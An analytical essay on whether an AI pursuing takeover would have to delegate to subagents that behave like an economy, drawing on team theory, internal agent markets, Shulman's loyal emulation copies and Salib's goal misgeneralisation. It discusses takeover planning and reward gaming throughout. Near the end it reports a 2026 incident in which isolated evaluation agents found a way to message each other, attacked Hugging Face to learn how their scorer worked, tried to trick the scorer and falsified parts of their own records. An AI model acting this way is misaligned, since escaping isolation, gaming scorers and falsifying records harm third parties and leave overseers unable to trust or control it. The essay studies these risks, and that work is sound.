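Even if a centre could receive and process every fact, the facts would take time to arrive. Hayek wanted decentralisation partly for this reason, so that people would use local knowledge promptly. An AI would also face some delay, because information cannot travel faster than light.

The far side of the Earth is about 20,000 kilometres away along the surface, and light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a signal takes about 0.2 seconds to go there and back. For a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human one, that would feel like 200 seconds. A subagent there that had to consult the centre before every decision would be like an employee who waits more than three minutes for each answer from head office.

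How much the delay matters depends on what the subagent controls. A cargo ship moves only a metre or two in 0.2 seconds, so a distant centre can direct it well. The delay is serious when events move as fast as the AI thinks, for instance in a cyberattack or a contest with another fast AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give automated share trading and combat drones as examples. They also expect AI agents to need some discretion to handle events their instructions don't cover.

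Van Zandt, an economist at INSEAD, modelled hierarchies that take time to process information. He found that the best hierarchies become smaller and more internally decentralised as their surroundings change faster, and larger and more centralised as they process information faster. An AI's speed should therefore help it centralise its dealings with slow things such as mines and shipping, but opponents as fast as it is should push it to delegate.

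Communication delays can force an AI system to delegate even when all its copies want the same thing. A copy in Sydney may have to respond to an attack before it can consult the original in London. The original can still review the response a moment later and change the copy's instructions, so the copy gains the authority to act first but not permanent control.

### The theory of teams

Deciding who should make a decision is a different problem from motivating that person to make it well. *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (Jensen and Meckling, 1992) analyses both problems and connects them to the cost of transferring information. The theory of teams does not deal with motivation. Jacob Marschak, who later developed the theory with Roy Radner, called the team "a particularly simple form of organization" in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955). Radner (2018)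 defines a team as a number of decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information.

The members choose their rules in advance. Let θ stand for the facts that matter, yᵢ for what member i observes, and dᵢ for the rule that turns this observation into an action. The team chooses the rules to maximise

E[u(θ, d₁(y₁), …, dₙ(yₙ))],

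where u is the payoff they all share and E is its average over everything that might be true. Each rule can use only what its own member observes. Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, contrasts this with older schemes in which the parts of an organisation send information to a centre that ultimately decides everything. In a team, he writes, "The decentralization is real."

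Arrow gives an example in which loyal managers lose value because they can't see one another's supplies. In a version with small numbers, two managers each have either 4 or 10 tonnes of a different material, with equal odds. One tonne of each material makes a unit of a product worth 1, while a tonne of either is worth 0.4 in another use. Arrow's general result is that every manager should contribute whatever he has, up to a common limit, and here the best limit is 4 tonnes. When both have 10, they make 4 units and use the other 12 tonnes elsewhere, for a total value of 8.8. If they had known each other's supplies, they would have made 10 units, worth 10. Both have 10 a quarter of the time, so they lose 0.3 on average, out of the 6.7 they could average if they knew. Better communication would help them, but neither would gain by deceiving the other.

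In some teams, even this loss is close to zero. *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams* (Arrow and Radner, 1979) studies a team with many production processes. One manager allocates resources using full information, and each process has a local manager who makes a further decision. When the team is large, letting the local managers share all their information adds approximately nothing to average output per process. An AI with thousands of factories might therefore control their supplies centrally and leave the rest to local subagents with very little lost output per factory. The result requires that conditions at different factories vary independently, so it might fail if a single attack or shortage affected them all. It also requires the centre to know enough to allocate the supplies well.

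### When a biased delegate is worth having

Suppose a central AI must send generators to a distant town that will need either 0 or 10 of them, with equal odds. The AI can't find out which in time, and its loss is the square of the difference between the number it sends and the number needed. If it sends q generators, its average loss is ½q² + ½(10 − q)², which is smallest when q is 5. It is then off by 5 in either case, so its loss is always 25.

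A local subagent can see what the town needs, but it may have a bias, b, which means it prefers to send b more than the right number. Its choice is always wrong by b, so the centre loses b² by delegating:

| Bias of the subagent | Loss if it decides | Loss if the centre guesses | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 | Delegate |
| 2 | 4 | 25 | Delegate |
| 4 | 16 | 25 | Delegate |
| 6 | 36 | 25 | Guess |

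Delegation pays whenever b² is below 25, and an unbiased subagent loses nothing at all.

The centre can sometimes do better by restricting the choice. If it allows only 0 or 10 generators, a subagent with a bias of 4 will choose correctly every time. When the town needs none, the subagent would like to send 4, and 0 is closer to 4 than 10 is. The restriction would backfire with a bias of 6, because the subagent would send 10 even when the town needed none. If a report could reach the centre in time, asking the subagent how many the town needs would work as well as restricting it, because a subagent with a bias below 5 would gain nothing by lying.

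Real decisions usually have many possible answers, which makes it easier for a biased agent to slant its reports. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a principal does better to delegate a decision to a better-informed agent than to ask for its advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. It also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. An AI that was very uncertain about local conditions might therefore give real authority to subagents that it didn't fully trust.

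If the town might need 0 or 20 generators instead, the centre would send 10 and lose 100, so it would accept any bias below 10. The greater uncertainty makes the centre tolerate a less loyal subagent, but it doesn't change the subagent's bias. Similarly, dispersed knowledge and delay can force an AI to delegate without giving its subagents separate goals. The third step of the argument therefore needs separate evidence about whether copies and other subagents stay loyal.

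## Markets inside a system with a single owner

An AI that had to delegate could give its subagents orders, or it could give them budgets and let them bid for work. The second arrangement would look much more like an economy, so if any form of delegation supports the argument's fourth step, it should be this one.

But prices can show which subagent is best placed to do a job, and they can also be what an AI has to pay for help from someone who is free to refuse. The argument depends on the second kind of price, because only an AI that must buy cooperation has lost control. Computer scientists have been designing internal markets for decades, mostly to find out which subagent should do which job.

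### Software that pays rent

In *Markets and Computation* (1988), Miller and Drexler proposed agoric systems, named after the Greek word for a marketplace, in which programs pay for memory and processor time and charge one another for services. A program that needs to answer quickly might rent fast, expensive memory, while a less urgent one uses the disk. If nobody wants a program enough to cover its rent, the system evicts it. They thought this would work better than a fixed rule for dividing up the machine's resources because, as in Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge, thousands of programmers each know things about their own programs that an operating system's designer doesn't.

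They also asked who would end up paying. The programs pass their costs on to the user, but if the user owns the machine and all the programs on it, the money "simply circulates inside the system" and nobody becomes richer or poorer. The owner gets useful information from the prices, but this takes some extra computing.

Miller and Drexler were more interested in open systems, where the programs belong to different people with different goals. In such a system, someone could earn money by letting strangers use their idle personal computer. The same auction software could run in both kinds of system, but in an open one the payments change what people can afford outside it.

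Miller and Drexler expected some orders to remain alongside prices, and predicted "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". Their reason was that bargaining and accounting have costs, which for very small tasks would exceed any benefit. The economist Ronald Coase used such costs to explain why firms exist. An AI would likewise have to choose between prices and orders for each task it gives its subagents.

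### How a reward travels backwards

The computer scientist Eric Baum, in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), described a learning program called Hayek that used an internal market to decide which of its many small agents should act. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, developed it further. The basic mechanism works like this:

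1. Each agent examines the problem as it stands and bids for the right to act next.
2. The highest bidder wins and pays its bid to whoever won the previous auction.
3. The winner acts, which changes the problem, and the agents bid again.
4. The agent that finishes the job collects a reward.

Suppose an owner pays 10 for a finished chip design. Agent A pays the house 2 for the right to start and draws a rough layout. Agent B pays A 5 to take over and arranges the circuits. Agent C pays B 8, completes the design and collects the 10. A and B each earn 3, and C earns 2.

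These profits add up to 8, which is the owner's 10 minus the 2 that went to the house. The payments between agents cancel out, so the agents as a group can get richer only by getting more from the owner. Baum and Durdanovic designed their rules to have this effect. Some agent owns everything of value at each moment, no agent has to trade, and whatever one agent pays, another receives. Under these rules, if the agents make only profitable trades, a newcomer can earn money only by increasing the total that the system receives from outside.

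The owner never has to work out how much A contributed. A earns money because B expects to sell the improved design to C, and C expects the reward. Agents that leave the problem in a useless state find no buyers and go broke.

#### Changing what the owner pays for

Now suppose the owner has been paying the 10 for fast chips and decides to pay only for chips that use little power. The agents carry on as before, since their bids are based on what used to sell. C buys a fast, power-hungry design for 8 and receives nothing for it. After a few losses like this C is bankrupt, so B can't sell its work and soon goes bankrupt too. New agents D and E replace them. D arranges circuits to save power, and E completes those designs.

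| | First agent | Second agent | Third agent | Owner pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner wants speed | A earns 3 | B earns 3 | C earns 2 | 10 |
| Owner now wants low power | A earns 3 | B earns 3 | C loses 8 | 0 |
| C has gone bankrupt | A earns 3 | B loses 5 | No buyer | 0 |
| D and E have entered | A earns 3 | D earns 3 | E earns 2 | 10 |

The owner changed only the final payment, but the whole market now serves a different goal. A's rough layouts suit both kinds of chip, so A earns the same as before and need not know that anything has changed. The agents only have to keep seeking money that comes from a single source, and never have to share the owner's goal.

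A national economy has no such source, because millions of buyers decide what to pay for, whereas the owner is the only final customer in the chip market. The owner got no usable designs during the adjustment, while C and B were failing, and losses would take longer to pass back through a longer chain. An owner in a hurry could delete C and B and install D and E directly.

Baum and Durdanovic's experiments with a Rubik's cube come close to a real test of this. In some runs they paid only for a fully unscrambled cube, and in others they paid for partial progress, measured in several ways, such as the number of coloured squares in the right place. When they paid for getting the small cubes right in a fixed order, the system learned to complete the first layer and two pieces of the next. When they paid for the number of correct squares, it learned to put about 20 more squares right, anywhere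 on the cube. These were separate runs that often differed in other ways too, so they don't show how quickly a working market would adjust to a change in what is paid for.

The machine did best at a puzzle called Blocks World, where it had to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time. In the best run, hundreds of agents acting in sequence solved almost 90% of problems with 200 blocks, with a reward only at the end. Other learning methods had managed at most 8 blocks. The agents also specialised without anyone assigning them roles. Some cleared wrong blocks away, about a thousand competed to add correct ones, and a few declared the job finished. For this result, however, Baum and Durdanovic had given the agents a ready-made function that counted the correct blocks. Without it, the system reached about 50 blocks.

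### *Economy of Minds*

In June 2026, Qi, Su and colleagues at Harvard, MIT and elsewhere revived the idea with language models in *Economy of Minds*. They built each agent from two written instructions, one for deciding when to bid and one for deciding what to do. All the agents in a population run on the same underlying model, which doesn't change during training. The agents bid, pay the previous winner and collect rewards much as Baum's agents did, and they also pay a periodic rent. The system removes agents that run out of money, makes altered copies of the richest ones, and rewrites some of the failed agents to correct what went wrong.

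Each agent's bid stays fixed once it has joined. A newcomer bids slightly more than the highest rival bid in the first auction it can enter, so it always gets at least one chance to act. If it bids more than its work is worth, it loses money until it disappears.

Qi and colleagues gave most of the agents some handicap. On the mathematics problems each could write only a short passage, and on the financial questions each had one of the four tools. The team compared these populations with unrestricted single agents and with other systems:

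| Task | *Economy of Minds* | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (Llama 3.1 8B) | 43.9% on average, 57.0% in the best run | 51.9% for a single agent |
| Financial research | 60.0% | 45.0% for a single agent, 50.0% for agents that debate |
| Scientific research | 8.5% on average, 20.0% at best | 1.8% on average, 5.0% at best for a self-improving agent system |
| Running neural networks on a chip (energy × delay, lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1 for a single agent, 80.2 for a specialised method |
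| Moving data between clouds (cost, lower is better) | 673 on average, 657 at best | 930 for an evolutionary coding agent |

On the mathematics task, the population improved greatly from its starting score of 15.9%, but it beat the single agent only in its best run and did worse on average. The financial test had only 20 questions, so the scores of 60% and 45% represent 12 and 9 correct answers. The gains in chip efficiency and data transfer are more convincing, though the single agent came within about 10% of the market on the chip task.

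Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. On the financial questions, the full version averaged 52.5%. The average fell to 48.0% without auctions, 33.5% without copies of the richest agents, and 26.0% without the corrected versions of failed agents. Most of the benefit on this task therefore seems to have come from copying successful agents and replacing failed ones, which an owner could also do using ordinary performance scores.

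During the final tests, the team switched off the payments, rewards and rent and froze the population. The agents' fixed bids still determined who acted. The market was therefore a way of training a workforce, and the owners could stop the economy afterwards without losing the workers. That would be hard to do in a real economy, where people work because they expect to be paid.

*Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article from the Harvard institute where some of the team work, reports that the populations had only 10 to 17 agents and that people still write the market's rules. The researchers plan to compare a market with a single model given the same amount of computation. They have not yet done so, and some of the market's advantage could come from using more computation on each problem.

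### Markets against managers

Recent comparisons give little reason to think that prices are the only workable way to coordinate many subagents, although these comparisons involve very few agents. If prices were the only way, an AI might have to accept whatever loss of control came with them.

Rohit Krishnan tested three ways of assigning work to AI models in *Why Coase needs Hayek* (2026), an essay on his blog, Strange Loop Canon. He wrote 15 tasks, five each in coding, reasoning and synthesis. In the first arrangement, a strong model did every task alone. In the second, a hub split each task among three workers, looked for faults in their answers and revised the result. In the third, a market, three models bid for each task, and the system chose a winner, judged its answer and updated its reputation. If the answer failed, another model could try.

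| | Average quality (out of 10) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 7.2 | $1.69 |
| Hub | 6.7 | $5.33 |
| Market | 7.2 | $1.34 |

The hub cost four times as much as the market and did worse. The market only matched the single model on quality, but at about four-fifths of the cost. It was much better at reasoning, scoring 7.1 against 5.1 for the single model and 5.2 for the hub. Much of that lead came from one probability problem, whose correct answer, 10/33, appeared only in the market's runs. On coding, the single model did best on two of the five tasks and the market on one. The market found no worker in four of its 15 coding runs.

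Krishnan attributes the market's success on reasoning tasks mainly to the chance to try again with a different model. The models were bad at judging their own abilities, so their bids carried little information. A manager could also give a failed task to another worker without any bidding. With only 15 tasks, we can't tell whether the prices contributed anything beyond those second attempts.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a much larger experiment, with 260 combinations of task, model and organisation. They gave each arrangement the same tools and a matched computing budget. In the centralised version, one agent divides the work and checks the results. In the decentralised version, the agents debate as equals until they agree, so it has no prices. The average success rates on five of the six sets of tasks were:

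| Task | One agent | Central coordinator | Debate among equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |

A coordinator helped most with financial analysis, where one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. It did badly in Minecraft, where each step depends on the last. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made it. A coordinated team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to checking the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory. The messages between agents used computing power that they needed for planning.

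Kim and colleagues also estimated how far the agents' mistakes spread. Compared with a single agent, errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked in isolation and their answers were simply combined, 7.8 when they debated, and 4.4 when a coordinator could catch some of the mistakes. In a takeover, where one careless act could expose the whole plan, the spread of errors might matter more than a few points of average performance. But once the researchers controlled for other features of the teams, error growth no longer helped predict which teams succeeded.

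Averaged across all the tasks, extra agents made almost no difference, and they tended to stop helping once a single agent could do about 45% of the work correctly. The models dated from 2025 or earlier. A stronger model would pass that level on more tasks, so it might gain less from helpers unless its owner also gave it much harder work.

### From a dozen agents to the whole world

The teams in Kim and colleagues' experiment had at most four agents. A coordinator who can supervise four agents may be overwhelmed by four million, which is one reason Qi and colleagues give for trying a market. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports some evidence of this strain in much smaller groups. When agents built web applications together, each agent processed the least text in groups of about eight, and more as the groups grew beyond that. A defender of the delegation argument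 could reasonably say that prices will matter most at sizes nobody has tested.

However, internal markets learn from repetition, which is a weakness at that scale. Baum and Durdanovic's agents practised on hundreds of thousands of puzzles before their bids became reliable. An AI might practise parts of a takeover in simulation, but it can't attempt the real thing thousands of times and let the unsuccessful agents go bankrupt. If a plan takes ten years and brings no reward until the end, nobody knows in the third year what a half-finished step is worth. The owner might do better to judge the step directly and give orders.

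The experiments also had clear scores, short tasks and no enemies. No agent could take its money elsewhere or refuse to be deleted. The experiments show that software can use prices without becoming independent of its owner, but they don't show whether more capable subagents, working for years and holding real resources, would remain as easy to control.

### When subagents begin to resemble firms

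The best case for the argument starts with the advantages that wealth gives agents in these systems. In Baum's machine, an agent can't bid more than it owns. Only the richer agents can create new ones, and they receive a share of their offspring's profits. A successful family of agents can therefore come to dominate the population, and its members may do most of the work the owner depends on.

Agents could also collude to keep their position. Qi and colleagues prove that bankruptcy eventually removes a group of colluding agents if every part of it that might survive would lose money in its dealings with everyone else. But a group that at least breaks even may persist, and could even become a monopoly. Suppose B and C in the chip example had driven out every other agent that could finish a design. The owner could delete them, but would get no chips until it had trained replacements. B and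 C would therefore have some of the bargaining power of the sole supplier of an essential part. They would have little of this power over an AI that kept many copies of its subagents in storage.

Agents in an internal market can also learn to game the reward. Baum and Durdanovic tried several ways of breaking their rule that trades must conserve money. Each time, the agents evolved to exploit the new source of money and stopped solving the hard problems. In the chip example, E might discover designs that use more power than the owner's test measures. E would still collect its 10, and D and A would get their usual payments, so the income of all three would depend on the flaw in the test.

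The payment that steered the market towards low power would steer it just as efficiently towards fooling the test. This would make the system less obedient, but not necessarily less unified. If the agents also tried to stop the owner from repairing the test, they would begin to act like a group with its own interests.

The argument becomes much stronger if subagents can sell to outsiders. Suppose a rival offers D 12 for the half-finished design that E buys for 8. E collects only 10 for the finished chip, so it can't match the offer. The owner must raise the reward for the finished chip above 12 or lose the design. If D can also use the rival's payment to buy its own hardware, it can leave, and the owner will have to compete for its services as it would for an independent firm's.

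But an owner can use internal prices without allowing such sales. Some companies make their divisions charge one another for parts but forbid them to sell to competitors. An AI that controlled its subagents' hardware and communications could impose the same rule, and D would then have to sell to E for 8 or not sell at all.

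## Whether copies and subagents stay loyal

Neither dispersed knowledge nor an internal market gives an AI's subagents separate goals, so the third step of the argument needs other support. Human organisations might provide it, since people who delegate rarely get quite what they wanted. But an AI, unlike any human employer, can delegate work to copies of itself.

### What delegation costs people

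Suppose a baker hires a manager to run her second shop. The manager would like to close early, give his cousin a job and avoid arguments with suppliers. The baker can visit without warning and go through the accounts, but this takes time. The manager can agree to tie part of his pay to the shop's profits, but he will want higher pay for taking the risk. He will still close early now and then, because at some point catching him costs the baker more than the early closing does. Economists call the total of the baker's time, the manager's extra pay and the remaining losses "agency costs".

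The baker has these costs because her manager arrived with his own wishes and she can't watch him all day. An AI might change both conditions. It could try to choose each subagent's initial goals, and it could record everything the subagent did. The research on agency that Hanson mentioned to AI Impacts may therefore be a poor guide, because it deals with agents who had their own interests before anyone hired them, whereas an exact copy begins with its principal's interests.

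### Losing control one layer at a time

The economist Oliver Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) models what happens when delegates delegate in turn. It measures control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. If this fraction is α and every manager has ten subordinates, the 10ⁿ workers n layers below the top carry out αⁿ of the original intention. It takes six layers to reach a million workers and nine to reach a billion.

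| Share that each layer carries out | Share left after 6 layers (a million workers) | Share left after 9 layers (a billion workers) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 39% |
| 99% | 94% | 91% |
| 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.1% |

These losses limit how large a firm can profitably grow. In a simplified version of the model, each worker costs 1 and produces 2 when doing exactly what the top wants, and managers cost nothing. If each layer preserves 90% of that value, a firm with six layers gets 1.06 from each worker and makes a small profit. With a seventh layer it gets only 0.96, so it loses money on each of its ten million workers. If each layer preserves 99%, the firm could profitably add layers up to the 68th, but it would then need more workers than there are atoms in the Earth. An AI could therefore escape this limit by cutting the loss at each layer from 10% to 1%, even if its delegates were still imperfect.

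An AI could also use fewer layers. If each manager could supervise 1,000 subordinates, a million workers would need only two layers. Even if each layer passed on only 90% of the intention it received, 81% of the original would remain.

The model doesn't distinguish between losses from misunderstanding and from disloyalty. A firm that loses 47% of its intentions to misunderstanding is wasteful, but its members are still working toward the same goals.

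The calculation also assumes that every layer loses the same share of what it receives, but an order could pass through many layers of copies almost unchanged if they all read it the same way. However, if the order contains a mistake that the original can't see, the copies probably won't see it either.

### Copies that don't have time to change

An early case for loyal copies concerned emulations of human brains. Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at Yudkowsky's institute, argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that emulations could form superorganisms. By this he meant groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. An organisation could keep such a workforce loyal as follows:

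1. Save the state of a promising emulation.
2. Put copies of it through psychological tests and staged situations, and observe their software directly, until their loyalties are clear.
3. Run as many copies of the tested version as the work requires.
4. Delete each copy after a short time and replace it with a fresh one from the same saved state.

An emulation that suspects it is being tested can behave well until the test ends, as a person can in a job interview. But unlike an interviewer, the organisation can run the same emulation through thousands of variations of the test without letting it remember any of them. The deletions address the worry that copies of one person will come to want different things as their experiences diverge.

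Many people would refuse to work on these terms, but the organisation needs only a few who accept, because it can copy them. Shulman cites a survey in which philosophers considered a person whose body is destroyed while an identical one is built elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Someone who thinks the person survives might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts the risk of death, if other copies carried on their projects.

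Shulman expected competition to favour these groups. If emulations were cheap to copy, wages would fall until they barely covered the rent on the hardware, and a group with even a modest advantage could then outbid the rest. A superorganism could gain that advantage by saving a worker when it was most alert and running a fresh copy for each short task, which he thought might multiply output severalfold. He made a similar case for intelligent software in general in a talk at Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010). The broader case matters here because the AI in the delegation argument needn't resemble a human brain.

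He also suggested a way for superorganisms with different goals to keep agreements. Each side would supply copies to a joint inspection team, which could look anywhere but could send only short, public messages. The sides would regularly reset the inspectors to an earlier state so neither side could use what the inspectors had seen to plan an attack. Subagents with different goals might bind themselves to a common plan in a similar way.

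#### Hanson's reply

Hanson disagreed in his Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*. He observed that both evolution and human organisations produce much more loyalty on small scales than on large ones. The parts of a brain share more values than the members of a species do, and a firm's staff share more than a nation's citizens do. He also noted that agents with identical values can still coordinate badly.

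Hanson thought Shulman was treating a mind's values as something like a small file that anyone could copy into any number of minds with almost no effort. He replied that in a large mind, the values may be hard to separate from everything else. As the parts of a large system adapt to different jobs, their values may change too, and detecting and removing the differences could take a lot of work.

The comparison of scales is based on a world where nobody could copy a mind. No government has been able to staff its civil service with a hundred thousand copies of one carefully tested official, so we can learn little from the limited loyalty of civil servants about what would happen if one could.

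Hanson's objection to short-lived copies is stronger. Copies that adapt to different tasks become good at them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into a single mind. If an AI keeps resetting its subagents to one version, that version may be worse at each task than a specialist would be. Shulman allowed for saving a new version of a copy after it has learned something, but the copy's values could also change during, say, a year of learning.

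An AI would have to balance its subagents' experience against their loyalty. Suppose a subagent needs five days to learn a job. If the AI resets the subagent to its untrained state every 20 days, the subagent spends a quarter of its time relearning. Resetting it every 100 days reduces that to a twentieth but gives its values five times as long to drift.

Hanson also argued that emulations could get most of the benefits of shared values more easily through property, contracts and trade. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that each copy would start with certain resources and would end when it could no longer pay to live. Society would need property rights anyway to stop emulations from robbing strangers, so applying them among copies of the same emulation would take little extra effort.

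This comes close to what the delegation argument needs, since it describes an economy made up of copies. But it's an argument about which arrangement would be cheaper in a society where somebody already enforces property rights. It doesn't show that one owner's copies must own property. Hanson also conceded that workers copied from a single, intensely trained emulation would find it easier to share values and so would coordinate a bit better, though he doubted that this would lead to much more coordination on larger scales. A takeover requires loyalty only among the subagents that carry it out, so if a few million would be enough, loyalty needn't extend to a whole civilisation.

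### A firm run by copies of one manager

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further than Shulman in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He imagines an AI version of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, whose copies replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers. The copies could set the strategy for every product, review every change to the code and answer every customer. Patel thinks this would eliminate the agency problem inside the firm, because every manager would want what the chief executive wanted and share his judgment.

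A central copy would also send out specialised versions of itself and absorb what they learned. They might send it summaries or pass on their internal representations directly, or the firm might edit the central copy's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. If this worked, it would answer Hanson's worry that short-lived copies waste what they learn. But a specialist whose values had drifted could also pass that change on to the central copy, which would have to check what it absorbed.

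Patel gives only a 25% chance that such firms will work roughly this way, and the merging is the most speculative part. Copies of today's language models can already read one another's notes, but each can process only a limited amount of text at once. Combining what a thousand specialists have learned into one model, without losing some of its earlier knowledge, is much harder.

We might compare the copies to the two halves of a brain, which don't pay each other. People need contracts and prices partly because they can't see one another's intentions and costs. Minds that could share their contents would need them less. But the halves of a brain share a body and are connected by a thick bundle of nerve fibres. Surgeons sometimes cut this bundle to treat severe epilepsy, and in some patients one hand has then undone what the other was doing. So a brain's unity depends on the connections between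 its parts as well as their common origin. Copies of an AI spread across many sites, or forced to stay silent to avoid detection, might have much poorer connections.

Patel expects the agency problem between shareholders and managers to get worse. The AI managers would know everything about the company, while the shareholders would know as little as they do now. The firm could therefore be very loyal internally and quite disloyal to its owners, a combination that an AI would need if it wanted to take control from people.

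### Goals that refer to the agent itself

The legal scholar Peter Salib is much less confident that an AI could trust its own creations. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that an AI would find it roughly as hard as humans do to align a more capable AI, that is, to give it the right goals. He mainly discusses whether an AI would build such a successor, but he also considers what happens when an AI copies itself.

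An exact copy starts with identical goals, but identical goals can conflict when they refer to the agent that has them. Two copies of a miser both want to own the same coin. Whether copying produces a colleague or a rival depends on what the original wants:

| What the original wants | What its exact copy wants | When they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep me running" | To keep the copy running | When there isn't enough hardware for both |
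| "Bend as much metal as I can" | To bend as much as the copy can | When metal or machines are scarce |
| "Get as much metal bent as possible, by anyone" | The same | Only if they disagree about how |

Salib expects goals of the first two kinds to be normal. Training usually has to reward a system for its own actions, because a system credited for every paper clip made anywhere in the world would learn very little. He infers that the system will probably develop goals that also refer to itself.

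But rewarding someone's own actions doesn't always make them self-centred. A nurse is paid for her own shifts and may still want her patients to recover when somebody else is on duty. Training could similarly produce an AI that wants the job done and doesn't care which copy does it. We can't infer this from the form of the reward, so we would have to test the resulting system.

#### Helpers that aren't copies

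An AI with many kinds of work would probably not use full copies of itself for all of it. Small specialised models cost less to run, and Patel expects automated firms to use many of them. Making one usually requires further training, which can change the model's goals as well as its abilities.

Salib describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers then put the AI in a place with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, even though it needed only half of them. It had learned a goal that matched the reward in training but differed from it elsewhere, a problem called goal misgeneralisation.

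The helpers an AI trains could also end up with goals different from its own. In Salib's example, an AI rewarded for making paper clips develops the goal of bending metal. It uses the same rewards to train a more capable helper, which discovers that casting is more efficient and develops the goal of casting instead. The first AI can't simply copy its real goal into the helper, because that goal is spread across billions of parameters that it may not be able to interpret.

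This is the best support for the third step so far. It applies to any AI that has to train new subagents and can't reliably control or inspect their goals. But Salib concludes that an AI that understood this danger would not improve itself until it had solved the problem. By the same reasoning, it might keep its subagents weak, use exact copies where it could, or delegate less. These precautions would make a takeover slower or more difficult, but they wouldn't turn the AI's subagents into an economy.

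Salib also argues that AIs with different goals may be better than people at overcoming collective-action problems, in which everyone would benefit from cooperating but each has a reason not to. He cites findings from algorithmic game theory. If he is right, subagents with separate goals could still act together against outsiders.

### Cooperation in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI unintentionally produced some evidence about how separate instances of a model treat one another. It ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether AI systems can exploit known software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but some found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files over several days, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research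 organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research and with access to OpenAI's records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) describes how the agents worked together.

Most of the activity came from instances of one unreleased model. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%, according to Greenblatt (2026). The agents weren't all exact copies in the relevant sense, because they had different tasks and had had different experiences before they met. But some had exactly the same task and teamed up with their duplicates.

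Each agent was trying to pass its own task, so its goal was self-referential in Salib's sense. But many of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and the agents working on them all wanted a way to trick the automatic scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. METR found that 533 agents had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90% of them joined it. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their tasks, but they thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

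Some agents took part in experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, to get information for what they called the collective. Other agents acted as recruiters and sought volunteers with little budget left. One recruiter told an agent that it had no chance of scoring anyway and could save hundreds of others. This resembles the self-sacrifice in Shulman's superorganisms, though the recruiters focused on agents with little to lose.

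Other agents put their own tasks first. One prepared a risky experiment but abandoned it shortly before finishing its task. It estimated that the experiment would help in less than 5% of cases and might have more than a 20% chance of doing harm. METR also found a few trades, including one in which two agents agreed to look after each other's work. At least one agent decided not to join the attack, which it called malicious.

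#### Orders without wages

The agents developed something like a management structure. One agent directed large projects involving hundreds of others, though it had no authority over them and paid them nothing. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments, and the agents who received them often passed parts on to others. METR found that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from this coordinator, directly or through other agents.

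The agents coordinated unevenly. When a shared file disappeared while the agent responsible for it was silent, another agent announced a deadline for objections, waited, and then restored the file from its own copy. The first agent later thanked it. In another case, an agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal. Agents also overwrote one another's work, and one accidentally impersonated another. At least 19 adopted digital signatures to prove who they were. This supports Hanson's point that agents with matching values can still coordinate badly. Even completely loyal copies would need procedures for these problems.

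#### Limits of the evidence

The incident counts against the idea that agents with separate goals will naturally form a market. These agents had separate tasks and mostly cooperated through requests, shared information and assignments. But cooperation was unusually easy for them because a trick that fooled the scorer for one agent would help the others, and no agent lost anything when another passed. They might have behaved very differently if only one could have passed.

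The 90% figure also covers only agents that had found the message board and stayed there, so we can't infer from it how the tens of thousands of others would have behaved. The investigators had too many records to read themselves and relied heavily on AI tools, which they said were often unreliable. They studied less than a week of activity, too short a time to show whether such loyalty would last for years.

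The agents were much more loyal to one another than to OpenAI. Subagents like these might treat an AI that relied on them the way they had treated OpenAI. The AI also might not be able to trust its records of their work. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained signs that an agent had falsified part of its own record, although every case the investigators found was a small test. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were mostly trying to trick the scorer. They also made little effort to disguise their written reasoning, so an overseer could have learned a lot about their plans by reading it. A subagent might be more careful if it expected the AI directing it to read its reasoning.

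### How reliably an AI must pass on its goals

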